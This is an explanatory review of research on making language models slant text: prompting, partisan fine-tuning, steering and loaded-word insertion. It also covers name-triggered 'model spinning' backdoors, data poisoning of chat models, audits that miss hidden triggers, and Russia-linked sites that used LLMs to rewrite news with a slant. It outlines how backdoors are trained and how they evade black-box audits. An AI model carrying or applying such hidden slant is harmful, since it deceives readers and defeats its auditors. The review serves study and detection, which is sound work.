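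A reversed model could still be useful for neutralizing text. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (2023) describes a related method for gender-fair language, in which a biased model rewrites fair text as unfair text and a second model learns to restore the original. The biased model's mistakes therefore end up in the second model's input, not in the text it learns to produce. A reversed model could similarly create biased versions of the 385,639 neutral sentences in the Wikipedia corpus, which have no biased partner.

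### Choosing where the word goes

The closest thing to a reversed system comes from research on disinformation. In *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang and McKeown (2022) wanted to train detectors on machine-made articles that resembled human propaganda, so they needed a model that could add loaded language. They started with news articles in which annotators had marked 2,547 pieces of loaded language. They kept the 1,017 that contained an adverb attached to a verb or an adjective attached to a noun, because removing that word left a plainer version.

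They first trained BART, the pretrained model that Zhong and colleagues used for neutralizing, to take a text with the loaded word removed and write out the original. About 25 percent of the time, BART failed to copy the rest of the text exactly. They then split the task in two, so that BART first inserted a blank into the sentence and then filled it, which reduced the failures to about 2 percent.

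In one example, "the scene of clashes" in Cairo became "the scene of deadly clashes". A thousand training examples were apparently enough, since BART could already produce ordinary English and only had to learn one narrow kind of change. But the user cannot choose which side the text favors, and even this small addition changes more than the tone, because "deadly" adds the claim that people died.

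### Getting opinion from a prompt

A model can also become more opinionated without further training. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, took 11,735 sentence pairs from Recasens and colleagues' collection and used each sentence as a prompt for GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models that simply continue a text. In one pair, romantic comedies are sometimes "dismissed" as "chick flicks" in the biased version and "called" that in the neutral version. GPT-2 continued the biased version with what most men think of the films and the neutral version with the history of the genre.

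Across all the pairs, GPT-2 used more emotional words after biased prompts. Positive words made up 5.0 percent of the text after biased prompts and 4.0 percent after neutral ones, and negative words made up 4.9 and 3.8 percent. For GPT-3, a classifier labelled 46 percent of sentences negative and 23 percent positive after biased prompts, compared with 30 and 16 percent after neutral ones. That leaves 31 percent of sentences neutral after biased prompts and 54 percent after neutral ones. The paper swaps these two figures, but then neither set of percentages adds up to 100.

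The same kind of classifier detected almost no difference between the biased and neutral prompts, so one loaded verb had a larger effect on the continuation than on the sentence it appeared in. The continuations became both more positive and more negative, so a loaded verb makes the text more opinionated without reliably pushing it toward one side. Patel and Pavlick found no clear relationship between this effect and model size. Current chatbots have extra training in following instructions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them.

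An explicit instruction gives more control. *DWReCO at CheckThat! 2023* (Schlicht, Khellaf and Altiok, 2023) used one to create extra training data for a program that classifies news sentences as subjective or objective. The researchers, who work at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, interviewed editors there and drew up a checklist of six subjective styles: emotional, propaganda, prejudiced, partisan, derogatory and exaggerated. They then gave two OpenAI models objective sentences with the prompt "Rewrite this sentence in [style] language".

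They also checked ten rewrites in each style for whether the text sounded like the requested style and whether it could have come from a news article. In English, rewrites that met one test often failed the other. All ten of the exaggerated rewrites by the older model, text-davinci-003, sounded exaggerated, but only three could have come from a news article. Five of its ten partisan rewrites sounded partisan, and nine could have come from a news article. Ten rewrites per style is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a rewrite that obviously follows the instruction is also easy for a reader to spot.

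Menzner and Leidner (2024), in *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization*, added control over the strength of the bias. They had GPT-4 write biased sentences of 27 types, each with a target strength between 0 and 1. For one type, the insinuating question, their example at 0.6 is about whether a community plan "also" serves a politician's campaign, while their example at 0.9 is about whether the "so-called" plan is just a ploy to fool voters.

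### Making a model take a chosen side

A developer who wants a model to favour the political left or right can fine-tune it on partisan text, tell it to in a prompt, or change the numbers inside it while it writes.

Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Viable Threat on News Reading*, fine-tuned one small GPT-2 model on 85,664 left-leaning American news articles and another on 44,004 right-leaning ones. Each model received the opening of a real article and wrote its own version. The researchers scored these versions with the same classifier that had labelled the training articles, on a scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right). By this measure, the machine-written articles leaned further to each side than the human-written ones.

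The researchers also asked 24 people with at least some college education to read ten short excerpts each and mark them "left", "right" or "can't say". They chose a side 92 percent of the time, which the paper describes as identifying a clear bias. But their choice agreed with the classifier only 63 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing, which suggests that many could not tell which way the text was slanted. The 92 percent is also weak evidence that readers noticed a slant, because all of the excerpts came from the slanted models and the study doesn't show how often the same people would have picked a side for an ordinary news story.

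Gupta and colleagues present their system as a way for a dishonest news aggregator to shift readers' opinions. They did not measure any change of opinion, and they list the effect on real readers as a question for future work.

Partisan news is a crude way to teach a model slanted wording. The researchers compared how often each word appeared in the left-leaning and right-leaning articles in their training data. The words that differed most were names, such as Aleppo and Netanyahu, while emotional words like "suspicion" were about equally common on both sides. A model trained on such articles will probably learn which people and places each side writes about, as well as how it writes.

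Newer models can take a side when asked, though unevenly. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,000 news articles and asked for short summaries that were left-wing, right-wing, centrist or faithful to the original. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, center or right. The table shows the share of summaries that received the requested label.

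| Model | Asked for left | Asked for right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 32% |
| Ministral 3 14B (best of four small open models) | 72% | 17% |

When a summary missed its target, the judge nearly always called it centrist rather than assigning it to the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about politics and that Grok 4 has looser restrictions, but they did not test this explanation.

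Part of the pattern may come from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Elsewhere in the study, it and the other commercial models used the "center" label too often when they rated real news articles, so some of the summaries it called centrist may have leaned as requested. If it is also slower to recognize right-wing framing, every model would look worse at writing it. Still, the same judge rated all the models, so the large gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 is probably real. Companies have since replaced several of these models, so the figures may not hold for the current ones.

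The third method is steering. As a language model reads and writes, it represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers, and steering means changing those numbers directly. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and recorded the numbers at each of its 32 layers. She then trained a simple classifier to predict each author's party from them. The classifier's weights define a direction, *w*, with Republican tweets toward one end and Democratic tweets toward the other. To steer the model, Tam changed the numbers at layer 18 as follows:

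*h*′ = *h* + *a*·|*h*|·*w*

Here *h* is the list of numbers, |*h*| is its length and *w* has a length of 1. *a* was between 0.15 and 0.3 for a push to the right, and between −0.15 and −0.3 for a push to the left. Pryzant and colleagues' neutralizing system uses nearly the same arithmetic, since it also adds a fixed list of numbers to mark a word for rewriting. To remove the partisan part instead of strengthening it, Tam subtracted the portion of *h* that lay along *w*.

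The two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart along this direction (Cohen's *d*). This measures how well the model's internal numbers separate the parties, not how much a text changes readers' views.

Tam tried the method on 150 prompts about contested political issues. In one example, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party" when pushed left and "the radical left" when pushed right. With the partisan part removed, it wrote that he represents Vermont in the Senate.

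Two of the five examples in Tam's paper do not fit well with her description of the changes as systematic and predictable. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether she pushed it left or right. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, it warned of a "grave threat" to democracy when pushed left and argued that a larger court would be constitutional when pushed right. Support for adding seats comes mostly from the left, and American conservatives usually oppose it, so both pushes on that question moved the model in the wrong direction.

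Removing the partisan direction did not reliably make the model neutral. Its output still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that one direction may capture only part of how the model represents partisanship, or that later layers may restore what she removed.

### What happens to the facts

These systems often changed a text's facts along with its tone, although a model could in principle change only the tone. Gupta and colleagues gave their right-leaning model a story about Donald Trump discussing farm labour with farmers at the White House. The model moved the meeting to San Jose and replaced the farm industry with the US economy. The researchers acknowledge that the generated articles contain false information, and they told their raters to ignore it.

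Small GPT-2 models make many mistakes of this kind whether or not they are meant to slant the text. But a system may also have to invent things because of how it uses its source. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) had models write left-wing, right-wing and unbiased articles from summaries of real ones. A model given only a summary has to make up any detail the summary leaves out.

With better models, many of the errors come from the opinion itself. Schlicht and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 a sentence that blamed higher tax rates on a shrinking national income. When asked for prejudiced language, the model wrote that "lazy minorities" had caused the fall in income. This false and racist explanation is not in the original, and it is hard to see how a model could make that sentence prejudiced without adding some claim about a group of people.

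Smaller changes are easier to miss. In *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, Heil and Bang (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite news sentences in the same six styles, then had it check its rewrites and revise any that were too weak. One original said that a trend "is expected to reverse" as soon as next month. The first rewrite described a "promising turnaround", and the revised one described a "glorious transformation" that was "destined" to arrive, which replaces a forecast with a certainty. In another case, a man had said that a new virus variant in the autumn would not surprise him, and the final version stated that the variant was inevitable. The prompt for the second pass told GPT-4o to preserve the subject matter, which does not rule out making a stronger claim about it.

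Steering produced the most serious errors. When Tam pushed the model to the right by the smallest amount she tested, it wrote that the Republican congressman Mo Brooks had called Medicare for All a massive tax increase of 20 to 30 percent. The model attributed the "grave threat" remark to Barack Obama. Tam could not find a source for any of these statements. The model usually named a real person from the appropriate side, which makes an invented quotation more believable. It also invented a byline when she removed the partisan direction, so steering cannot be the only cause. The prompts were unfinished sentences with no source text, and a small model had to complete them from memory.

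None of this shows that a current model must distort facts when asked for a slant. A user can supply the source and tell the model to keep every name, number and attribution. Kennedy and colleagues gave their models full articles but scored only the political lean of the summaries, so we can't tell from their results whether the models that complied best also changed the most facts.

### Data, control and accuracy compared

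| Method | Data used | Access needed | Control over side | Effect on facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed Wikipedia pairs (untested) | Up to 181,496 pairs | Ability to train the model | None without extra labels | Would teach some unsupported claims |
| Inserting loaded words (Huang and McKeown) | 1,017 examples | Ability to train the model | None | Copies the other words exactly about 98% of the time, but the new word can add a claim |
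| Fine-tuning on partisan news (Gupta and colleagues) | 44,004 or 85,664 articles | Ability to train the model | One model for each side | Changes places and subjects |
| Prompting (Schlicht and colleagues, Kennedy and colleagues) | None, or a few examples | Any chatbot | Good in some models, weaker for the right | Can add false claims; not measured for the newer models |
| Steering (Tam) | 190,491 labelled tweets | The model's internal numbers | Either side, but unreliable | Invents quotations from real people |

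The accuracy column does not rank the methods fairly, because the models differ in age and size and the tasks differ. A fair comparison would use the same model and articles for every method, and would check both the lean of the text and its facts.

Prompting is the easiest choice for most people. It needs no training data, and a user can change the side, style or strength of the opinion by editing a sentence. But the model may soften the opinion, and the prompt must include the instruction each time. Fine-tuning takes more work but produces a model that leans without being instructed to. That would suit a company that wanted a slanted product, or someone who wanted to publish a slanted model. Steering is easy to adjust or reverse, since the developer only changes *a*, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware has that access for an open model,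 but ordinary customers of a closed model do not.

### Detector training, opinion writing and misuse

Most of the researchers who built these systems wanted to detect slanted text. Biased examples with reliable labels are scarce, and a model can produce thousands of them with little effort. So far, they have helped detection only slightly.

Schlicht and colleagues' detector scored an F1 of 0.79 in English when trained without rewrites, and 0.81 with partisan rewrites, the best set. In Turkish, a mixture of all the styles raised the score from 0.84 to 0.87. In German, no subjective style helped, and ordinary paraphrases did slightly better than the original data alone. The team won first place in English at CheckThat!, a yearly competition, with an entry that replaced some objective sentences with partisan rewrites. The rewrites may not explain the win, because that version scored 0.78 in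 the researchers' own comparison, slightly below the 0.79 without rewrites.

Heil and Bang got worse results two years later. Their best detector scored 0.77 on validation data when they trained it on only the original sentences. Adding GPT-4o's rewrites lowered this to 0.68 or 0.64, depending on how many they added. The corrected rewrites raised it to 0.74 or 0.71, still below 0.77. A second detector did improve with corrected rewrites, but the average scores in the paper do not match the scores for the two classes, so the size of the gain is unclear. Their official entry used no synthetic data and finished 16th out of 24.

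The benefit of adding Huang and McKeown's loaded language to the training data was also uncertain. Removing those examples lowered the detectors' scores by 0.7 to 3.5 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100, but the standard deviation between repeated runs was 1.4 to 6.2 points. Menzner and Leidner's model trained on GPT-4's biased sentences caught 89 percent of the biased sentences in a test set, more than any of their other fine-tuned models. But a model trained on real, human-labelled sentences had the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. Machine-made bias may be so obvious that a detector trained on it flags too much ordinary strong language as biased.

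Opinion writing is a more straightforward use. People write editorials, campaign leaflets and debate speeches to argue for a side, and their readers expect it. A model that always takes a centrist position is poorly suited to this work, and it is unfair if a model argues well for the left but not for the right. If Kennedy and colleagues' figures are accurate, most of these models would have given less help to someone writing a conservative column than to someone writing a progressive one.

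The same abilities let a publisher slant a text that readers take for plain reporting. Huang and McKeown recognized this risk and released their detectors and generated articles but not the generator. That was a sensible precaution in 2022, but it offers little protection now that anyone can ask a chatbot for an emotional or partisan rewrite. Restrictions on a single tool also can't separate honest uses from misleading ones, because the same paragraph can be an honest editorial or a misleading news report depending on how the publisher presents it.

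We know much less about whether any of this text persuades people. Huang and McKeown came closest to testing this when they had crowdworkers rate how plausible the generated articles were and how much the propaganda had affected that rating. For articles rated highly plausible, 29.2 percent of the workers said the propaganda had affected them strongly. That figure reflects invented statements from authorities as well as loaded words, and it concerns whether a story seemed true, not what people thought about its subject. It also depends on people knowing what influenced them, and in the crime metaphor experiments very few participants named the metaphor.

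If a model slants everything it writes, outsiders can check for this by giving it neutral articles and comparing its output with the originals. This check is much less likely to work if the developer has trained the model to add opinion only when a particular name appears.

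## Model spinning: opinion that appears only when a chosen name is mentioned

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built models with this kind of hidden slant. One model summarizes news articles normally unless they contain a chosen word, which was "Bolshevik" in most of the tests. When the word appears, the summary usually stays on topic but is more likely to sound favourable. The researchers call this model spinning, after the spin that political press offices put on events. Their models were small and are now out of date, but later researchers have produced similar behaviour in chatbots.

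### Why spinning is possible

Model spinning is a type of backdoor, a behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Earlier backdoors forced a wrong answer. For example, a program that sorts texts into positive and negative might label a hostile text positive whenever it contained the trigger, a mistake that anyone who read the text could see.

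Two careful editors will summarize the same article differently, and both versions can be acceptable. An attacker can therefore train a model to prefer acceptable summaries that flatter the chosen person or company. This wouldn't work for a task with only one correct output, such as labelling the nouns and verbs in a sentence, because any change would be an error.

Ordinary fine-tuning on slanted text requires a supply of such text, and none exists for a new product or an unknown politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got around this with a second model, a ready-made classifier that rates text as positive or negative. They trained the summarizer toward four goals at once:

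- on ordinary articles, write summaries close to those that people wrote
- on articles with the trigger, write summaries that the classifier rates as positive
- on articles with the trigger, still stay close to the human summaries
- on ordinary articles, avoid summaries that the classifier rates as positive

The last two goals have less weight than the first two, but the attack fails without them. When the researchers removed both, the classifier rated nearly all the summaries of trigger articles as positive, but those summaries shared almost no words with the human-written ones. The model had learned to produce text that scored as positive regardless of what the article said.

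### How much the summaries changed

The main experiment used a small version of BART and about 204,000 BBC news articles with short summaries. To test the model, the researchers took other BBC articles, replaced a name in each with the trigger, and compared the summaries.

The classifier rated 41.2 percent of a normal model's summaries as positive, compared with 65.3 percent of the spun model's summaries with the trigger and 40.3 percent without it. Quality barely changed when the trigger was present, with ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for how many single words a summary shares with a human one, falling from 41.7 to 40.2.

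The researchers also trained models toward five other targets. For two of these, the second model judged whether a summary supported the idea of "success" or "disaster".

| Target | Normal model | Spun model with trigger | Rise in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | 24.1 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | 14.8 |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% | 13.4 |
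| "Success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | 28.8 |
| "Disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | 38.3 |

We shouldn't take these percentages literally, because it's implausible that nearly a third of ordinary BBC-style summaries are toxic. The percentages may be average scores rather than counts of summaries, since an earlier version of the paper, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), gives some of the same results as sentiment scores between 0 and 1.

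A bigger problem is that the classifier used in training also scored the results, so a summary could score well without a human reader finding it favourable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test the spun text on readers, and they leave it to future studies to find out whether such text is believable or persuasive.

The effect also depended heavily on the name. Across fifteen triggers, the rise in positive summaries ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". Three were joke names, such as "Marsha Mellow", and each produced a rise of more than 20 points, so an attacker evidently doesn't need existing text about the target.

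Results on other kinds of text were less consistent. With articles from 38 news publishers, the rise was only 2.5 points. With patents, 91.7 percent of the spun model's summaries were positive when the trigger was present, compared with 83.6 percent for a normal model. Without the trigger, the spun model's figure dropped to 44.3 percent. Most of the gap between the spun model's two figures came from this drop, which someone comparing the model with a normal one would easily notice.

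### Outputs that were slanted, false or absurd

One test article was about an escaped lion. The normal model called it "a three-year-old lion", while the model with a positive spin wrote, "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." The model with a negative spin added that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier. The article reported that attack, but it involved a different lion, at a park near Johannesburg. The negative summary's slant comes from the choice of fact rather than from a loaded adjective, although the researchers had trained the model only to satisfy a sentiment classifier.

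Other outputs were false. A second article described the election campaign in Livingston, a Scottish town. The "success" model generated a story about the Labour Party's victory, though nobody had voted yet. The "disaster" model generated the claim that people were about to "elect a wrecking ball for disaster-hit devastation". The earlier version of the paper has an example about Michelin buying a tyre-fitting business. In the normal summary, the price was undisclosed. The spun summary gave a price of £1.5 billion and a target of raising sales by 20 percent.

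Spun free text was clumsier still. When the researchers spun a small GPT-2 model toward positive sentiment, its score on the sentiment classifier rose from 48.3 to 94.4 percent. But in the published examples, the model did this largely by repeating "fantastic", even in a story about a killing. Text that few readers would take seriously can therefore get a very high sentiment score.

Translation was harder to spin. A spun translation model produced the phrase "a disgraced lion", but its BLEU score for German fell from 39.4 to 32.1. The researchers think this is partly because the texts were short, so changing one word could alter the meaning.

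The attack can still work when the model's output is false. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that propaganda has to be plausible in context but doesn't have to be true, and that people often share links without reading the article.

### Why quality scores miss the slant

Like BLEU, ROUGE measures only shared words. One of the spun models, trained to insult, wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa." This has 12 words, and 9 of them also appear in the human summary, which has 20 by ROUGE's way of counting. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of both summaries:

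2 × 9 / (12 + 20) = 0.56, or 56 out of 100

The normal model's summary of the same article scored only 47.6. "Lazy" lowers the score as much as "young" would, since neither word is in the human summary.

Averaging hides the problem further. If the chosen name appears in one article out of a thousand, a fall of 1.5 points on those articles lowers the overall average by 0.0015 points, so a developer who checks only the average will see nothing wrong.

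### Testing one name at a time

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a test that doesn't require access to the model's internals or knowledge of the direction of its bias. An auditor has the model summarize a set of articles with and without a candidate name inserted, then uses another program to measure how much the two summaries of each article differ in meaning. The average difference across all the articles is *x*, which is calculated for each name.

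Any name will change the summaries somewhat, so the test looks for names that change them unusually much. It flags a name if

(*x* − *M*) / (1.4826 · *D*) > 2.24

where *M* is the median of *x* across all the names and *D* is the median distance of the names from *M*. Suppose *M* is 0.30 and *D* is 0.02. A name with an *x* of 0.33 then scores about 1.0 and passes, while one with an *x* of 0.40 scores about 3.4 and the test flags it.

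The researchers tried this on three models with "Twitter" as the trigger, using the names of 40 large companies as candidates. The test identified Twitter. Facebook also got a high score, probably because the two names are close in meaning. An attacker can try to evade the test by training the model to change its summaries less, but this also weakens the slant.

The main weakness is that the auditor has to guess the name. A realistic list would be much longer than forty companies, because it would include every politician, company, product and cause that someone might pay to promote or attack. The model would have to summarize the whole set of articles again for each name. An attacker who chose a candidate for a local council would probably go undetected. A flagged name also shows only that the output changed a lot, so someone still has to read the summaries to check for slant.

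Removing a spin may be easier than finding it. In the earlier version of the paper, further training on clean articles lowered the sentiment score on trigger articles to 0.45, close to a normal model's 0.41. This retraining doesn't require knowing the trigger name, but it requires control of the model, which readers of its summaries don't have.

### Planting slant through training data

An attacker may also be able to slant a model that someone else trains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had their spun summarizer write about 80,000 slanted summaries and added them to the original BBC data. A new model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries 53.7 percent of the time when the trigger was present, so about half of the effect carried over. But the slanted summaries made up 28 percent of the mixture, far more than an outsider could usually add.

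Chat models seem to need much less training data to become biased. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model, including on questions outside the training examples. It also covers work in which researchers trained a model to respond as if the user had added an instruction such as "describe Joe Biden negatively".

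In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained four small open chat models on 100 negative answers about one public figure and 100 balanced answers on other subjects. Afterwards, between 73 and 88 percent of the models' answers about that person were negative, while most answers on other subjects stayed positive. About 87 percent of the answers about the person used hedging phrases such as "supposedly influential", which are a form of epistemological bias.

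Chat models are apparently easier to make hostile than favourable. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 tests, mostly on a version of Llama 2, and assumed that the attacker was the model's own builder. Another model rated how negative the answers were from 0 to 1. The normal model scored 0.13, the most hostile spun model 0.61, and the most favourable 0.10, which is hardly different from normal. Chat models already describe most things favourably, so there is little room for more praise. The 2021 summarizers responded more to positive spin than to negative spin, probably because news summaries already lean negative.

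Das and colleagues also found that most of the spun models did nearly as well as the original on a standard multiple-choice exam. General benchmarks, like ROUGE, therefore don't detect this kind of slant. Two existing methods of removing backdoors reduced the slant but either made the model less capable or required a lot of computing.

Someone with no access to a developer's data could try to add text to it by posting comments on public web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 0.13 percent of pages would both accept such a comment and pass through a typical developer's filters with it intact. They did not post anything on real sites.

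They then trained small models on data that included text promoting one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of promotional text, their largest model favoured the promoted brand 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After further training as a chatbot, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6. That is reassuring, but the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much bigger ones.

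Filtering the data may not be enough when an attacker can supply the fine-tuning examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed every visible reference to a target from such examples and still produced models, including a version of GPT-4.1, whose output favoured it. Audits after training sometimes detected the bias.

### Auditing chat models for hidden slant

Min and colleagues audit models by comparing them with one another. They ask a model about a topic in many different ways and flag a case if nearly all its answers agree with each other but conflict with those of most other models. For the four models they had slanted themselves, they flagged 71 to 100 percent of the questions about the target.

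They also ran it on five ordinary models, including GPT-4o, and found unusual answers on 9 of 12 sensitive topics. For example, a Mistral model was uniformly positive about Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety, while other models raised concerns about transparency. The method will miss a slant that most models share. Like the 2021 test, it also needs a list of topics and names in advance.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 models. Some of these models became negative whenever a prompt concerned a certain famous person. Trying possible triggers one by one found the right one wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included it in their list of about 24,000 otherwise random candidates. A real auditor couldn't be sure that a list contained the right trigger. Automated searches that started without a list never found it, and no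 method in the study found every backdoor.

Even knowing the name may not help auditors much. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing when they didn't know the politician's name, and only a little more when they did.

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's weights, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does, which could remove the need to guess it. However, the trigger in that paper is an artificial phrase that makes the model agree with a user's wrong answers. A common name that appears throughout the training data could be much harder to find.

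None of these studies found a company deliberately adding a slant to a product, and this would be hard to prove from the product's answers alone. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that popular models' evaluations of political figures differ depending on where the developers are based and which language the user writes in. Such differences can come from ordinary training data. To show that someone had added one on purpose, an auditor would probably need the training records, which an attacker would have good reason to delete.

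## News sites that used language models to rewrite articles with a slant

In 2023, the operators of DCWeekly, a website that posed as a Washington news outlet, used a language model to rewrite real news stories to favour one side. The operators of CopyCop, a larger network of fake news sites with ties to DCWeekly, did the same. Both groups repeatedly left the instructions, or the model's comments on them, in published articles by mistake, which makes it much easier to prove that they asked for a slant.

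### How DCWeekly made its articles

In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) linked DCWeekly to Russia. The two Clemson University researchers found that the site had relaunched in 2021 at an internet address it shared with the personal websites of John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. The 17 journalists listed on the site appear to be fictional. The photograph of "Jessica Devlin", its senior political correspondent, shows the author Judy Batalion.

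At first, DCWeekly's operators copied whole stories from other outlets. For more than a year, most came from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. A find-and-replace program replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's, which led to mistakes such as calling the founder of The Gateway Pundit "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft".

On September 20, 2023, a new kind of story began to appear, with more than 100 published a day. The stories averaged about 200 words, and their wording appeared nowhere else online, but most had the same pictures and reported the same facts as a Fox News story from the same day. One ended with a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Language models often output the wrong version name for themselves, so the note is better evidence that the model was OpenAI's than that it was GPT-3.

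Leftover text in other articles suggests how the process worked:

1. A model gave each Fox News story a score for importance.
2. The operators, or their software, probably used the scores to choose stories.
3. A model rewrote the chosen stories, with instructions to leave out any mention of news networks or authors and to take a particular tone.
4. The site published the model's whole reply, including any comments at the end.

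The scoring means the model may have helped slant the choice of stories as well as their wording. Three articles ended with an explanation of their score, which was 75 each time. In one, the reason was that alleged abuses by the US tax service could affect public trust in government.

The rewriting could add plain opinion. Fox News had reported that Republicans blamed Senator John Fetterman for a change to the Senate's dress code. DCWeekly's version added, "It seems like the rules only apply to some and not others." A reader can easily recognize this sentence as a comment, unlike a loaded verb.

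### Leftover instructions as evidence of intent

Chat models often add a remark after finishing a task, and DCWeekly's operators evidently published many replies without reading them. Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the rewritten stories contained such a remark. The remark under the Fetterman story described its "cynical tone" as "in line with the given instructions". Another described an article that "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

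These notes are the model's summary of its instructions and may be inaccurate, but many of them agree with each other, and the articles support them. Dozens of DCWeekly's stories about the war between Israel and Hamas made cynical references to "big corporations" and "pharma", which had nothing to do with the news. One included a note from the model that these subjects came from its initial instructions and were not relevant. The operators had apparently attached the same list of heroes and villains to every story.

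The notes are good evidence of what the operators wanted, but not of how slanted the average article was. At least once, the model wrote a neutral article with a note that it had not followed the "biased preferences" in its instructions. At the other extreme, the first day's rewrites were cynical about everything. A weather report on Hurricane Lee became an attack on Fox Weather for "Profiting off Fear and Misery", and a report on a September 11 ceremony became "Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". In Schlicht and colleagues' experiments, too, rewrites with an obvious style often didn't sound like news.

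### DCWeekly before and after the change

The operators switched methods almost overnight, so researchers could compare the site before and after the switch. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before the change | 1 | 2.4 |
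| Average topic entropy of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The rise in output is clear, but the language model may not have caused all of it. Copying and pasting already took very little effort, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. The model probably helped more by letting the operators use different sources. Stories from RT and The Gateway Pundit already had the slant the operators wanted. With a model, they could take a more ordinary news story, add the slant and hide where the story came from.

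The evidence on the range of topics is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a program that sorted the site's vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each one. They then calculated each article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* · log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of about 0.69. The researchers averaged the articles' entropies and took the rise from 0.29 to 0.45 as a sign that the site covered more topics. Strictly, the rise shows that the average article mixed more topics, since a site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0.

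The other scores in the table come from a second model, which rated from 0 to 1 how well each article supported a statement such as "The text mentions guns." They compare June with October. Mentions of guns and crime rose even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, but the operators had also switched to Fox News as a main source, so some of the change may come from Fox's choice of topics.

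### What readers thought of the articles

Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed each participant articles from only one period. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Agreement was substantially higher than the baseline after people read articles from either period. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale (*P* = 0.513), or about 0.05 points on the original scale. This difference and its *P* value imply that the true difference was probably below 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Rewriting is therefore unlikely to have made the site much less credible, at least with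 these 20 articles.

The experiment gives some evidence that propaganda of this kind can change what people say they believe just after reading it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of added opinion, because both sets of articles were propaganda. One DCWeekly article called Russia's invasion a "series of clashes between the two neighboring countries", which is misleading but contains no emotional words. To measure the effect of the model's slant, researchers would have to give some people the Fox News original and others the rewrite.

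The participants had also agreed to read the articles for a study, while visitors to a real website can leave after the headline. The survey measured agreement immediately, so it can't show whether anyone's view had changed a few weeks later.

### CopyCop

DCWeekly was one of several such sites. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, described a network of fake American, British and French news outlets with names like *The Boston Times* and *Miami Chronicle*. The company connected the sites to DCWeekly through shared security certificates and a shared visitor-counting system. By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. Dougan said he owned the new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

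CopyCop used a method similar to DCWeekly's but drew on a wider range of sources. The operators took stories from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian media such as Gazeta.ru. A model rewrote them, translating where necessary, and each site appeared to publish automatically every hour. Recorded Future found many signs that the model was OpenAI's.

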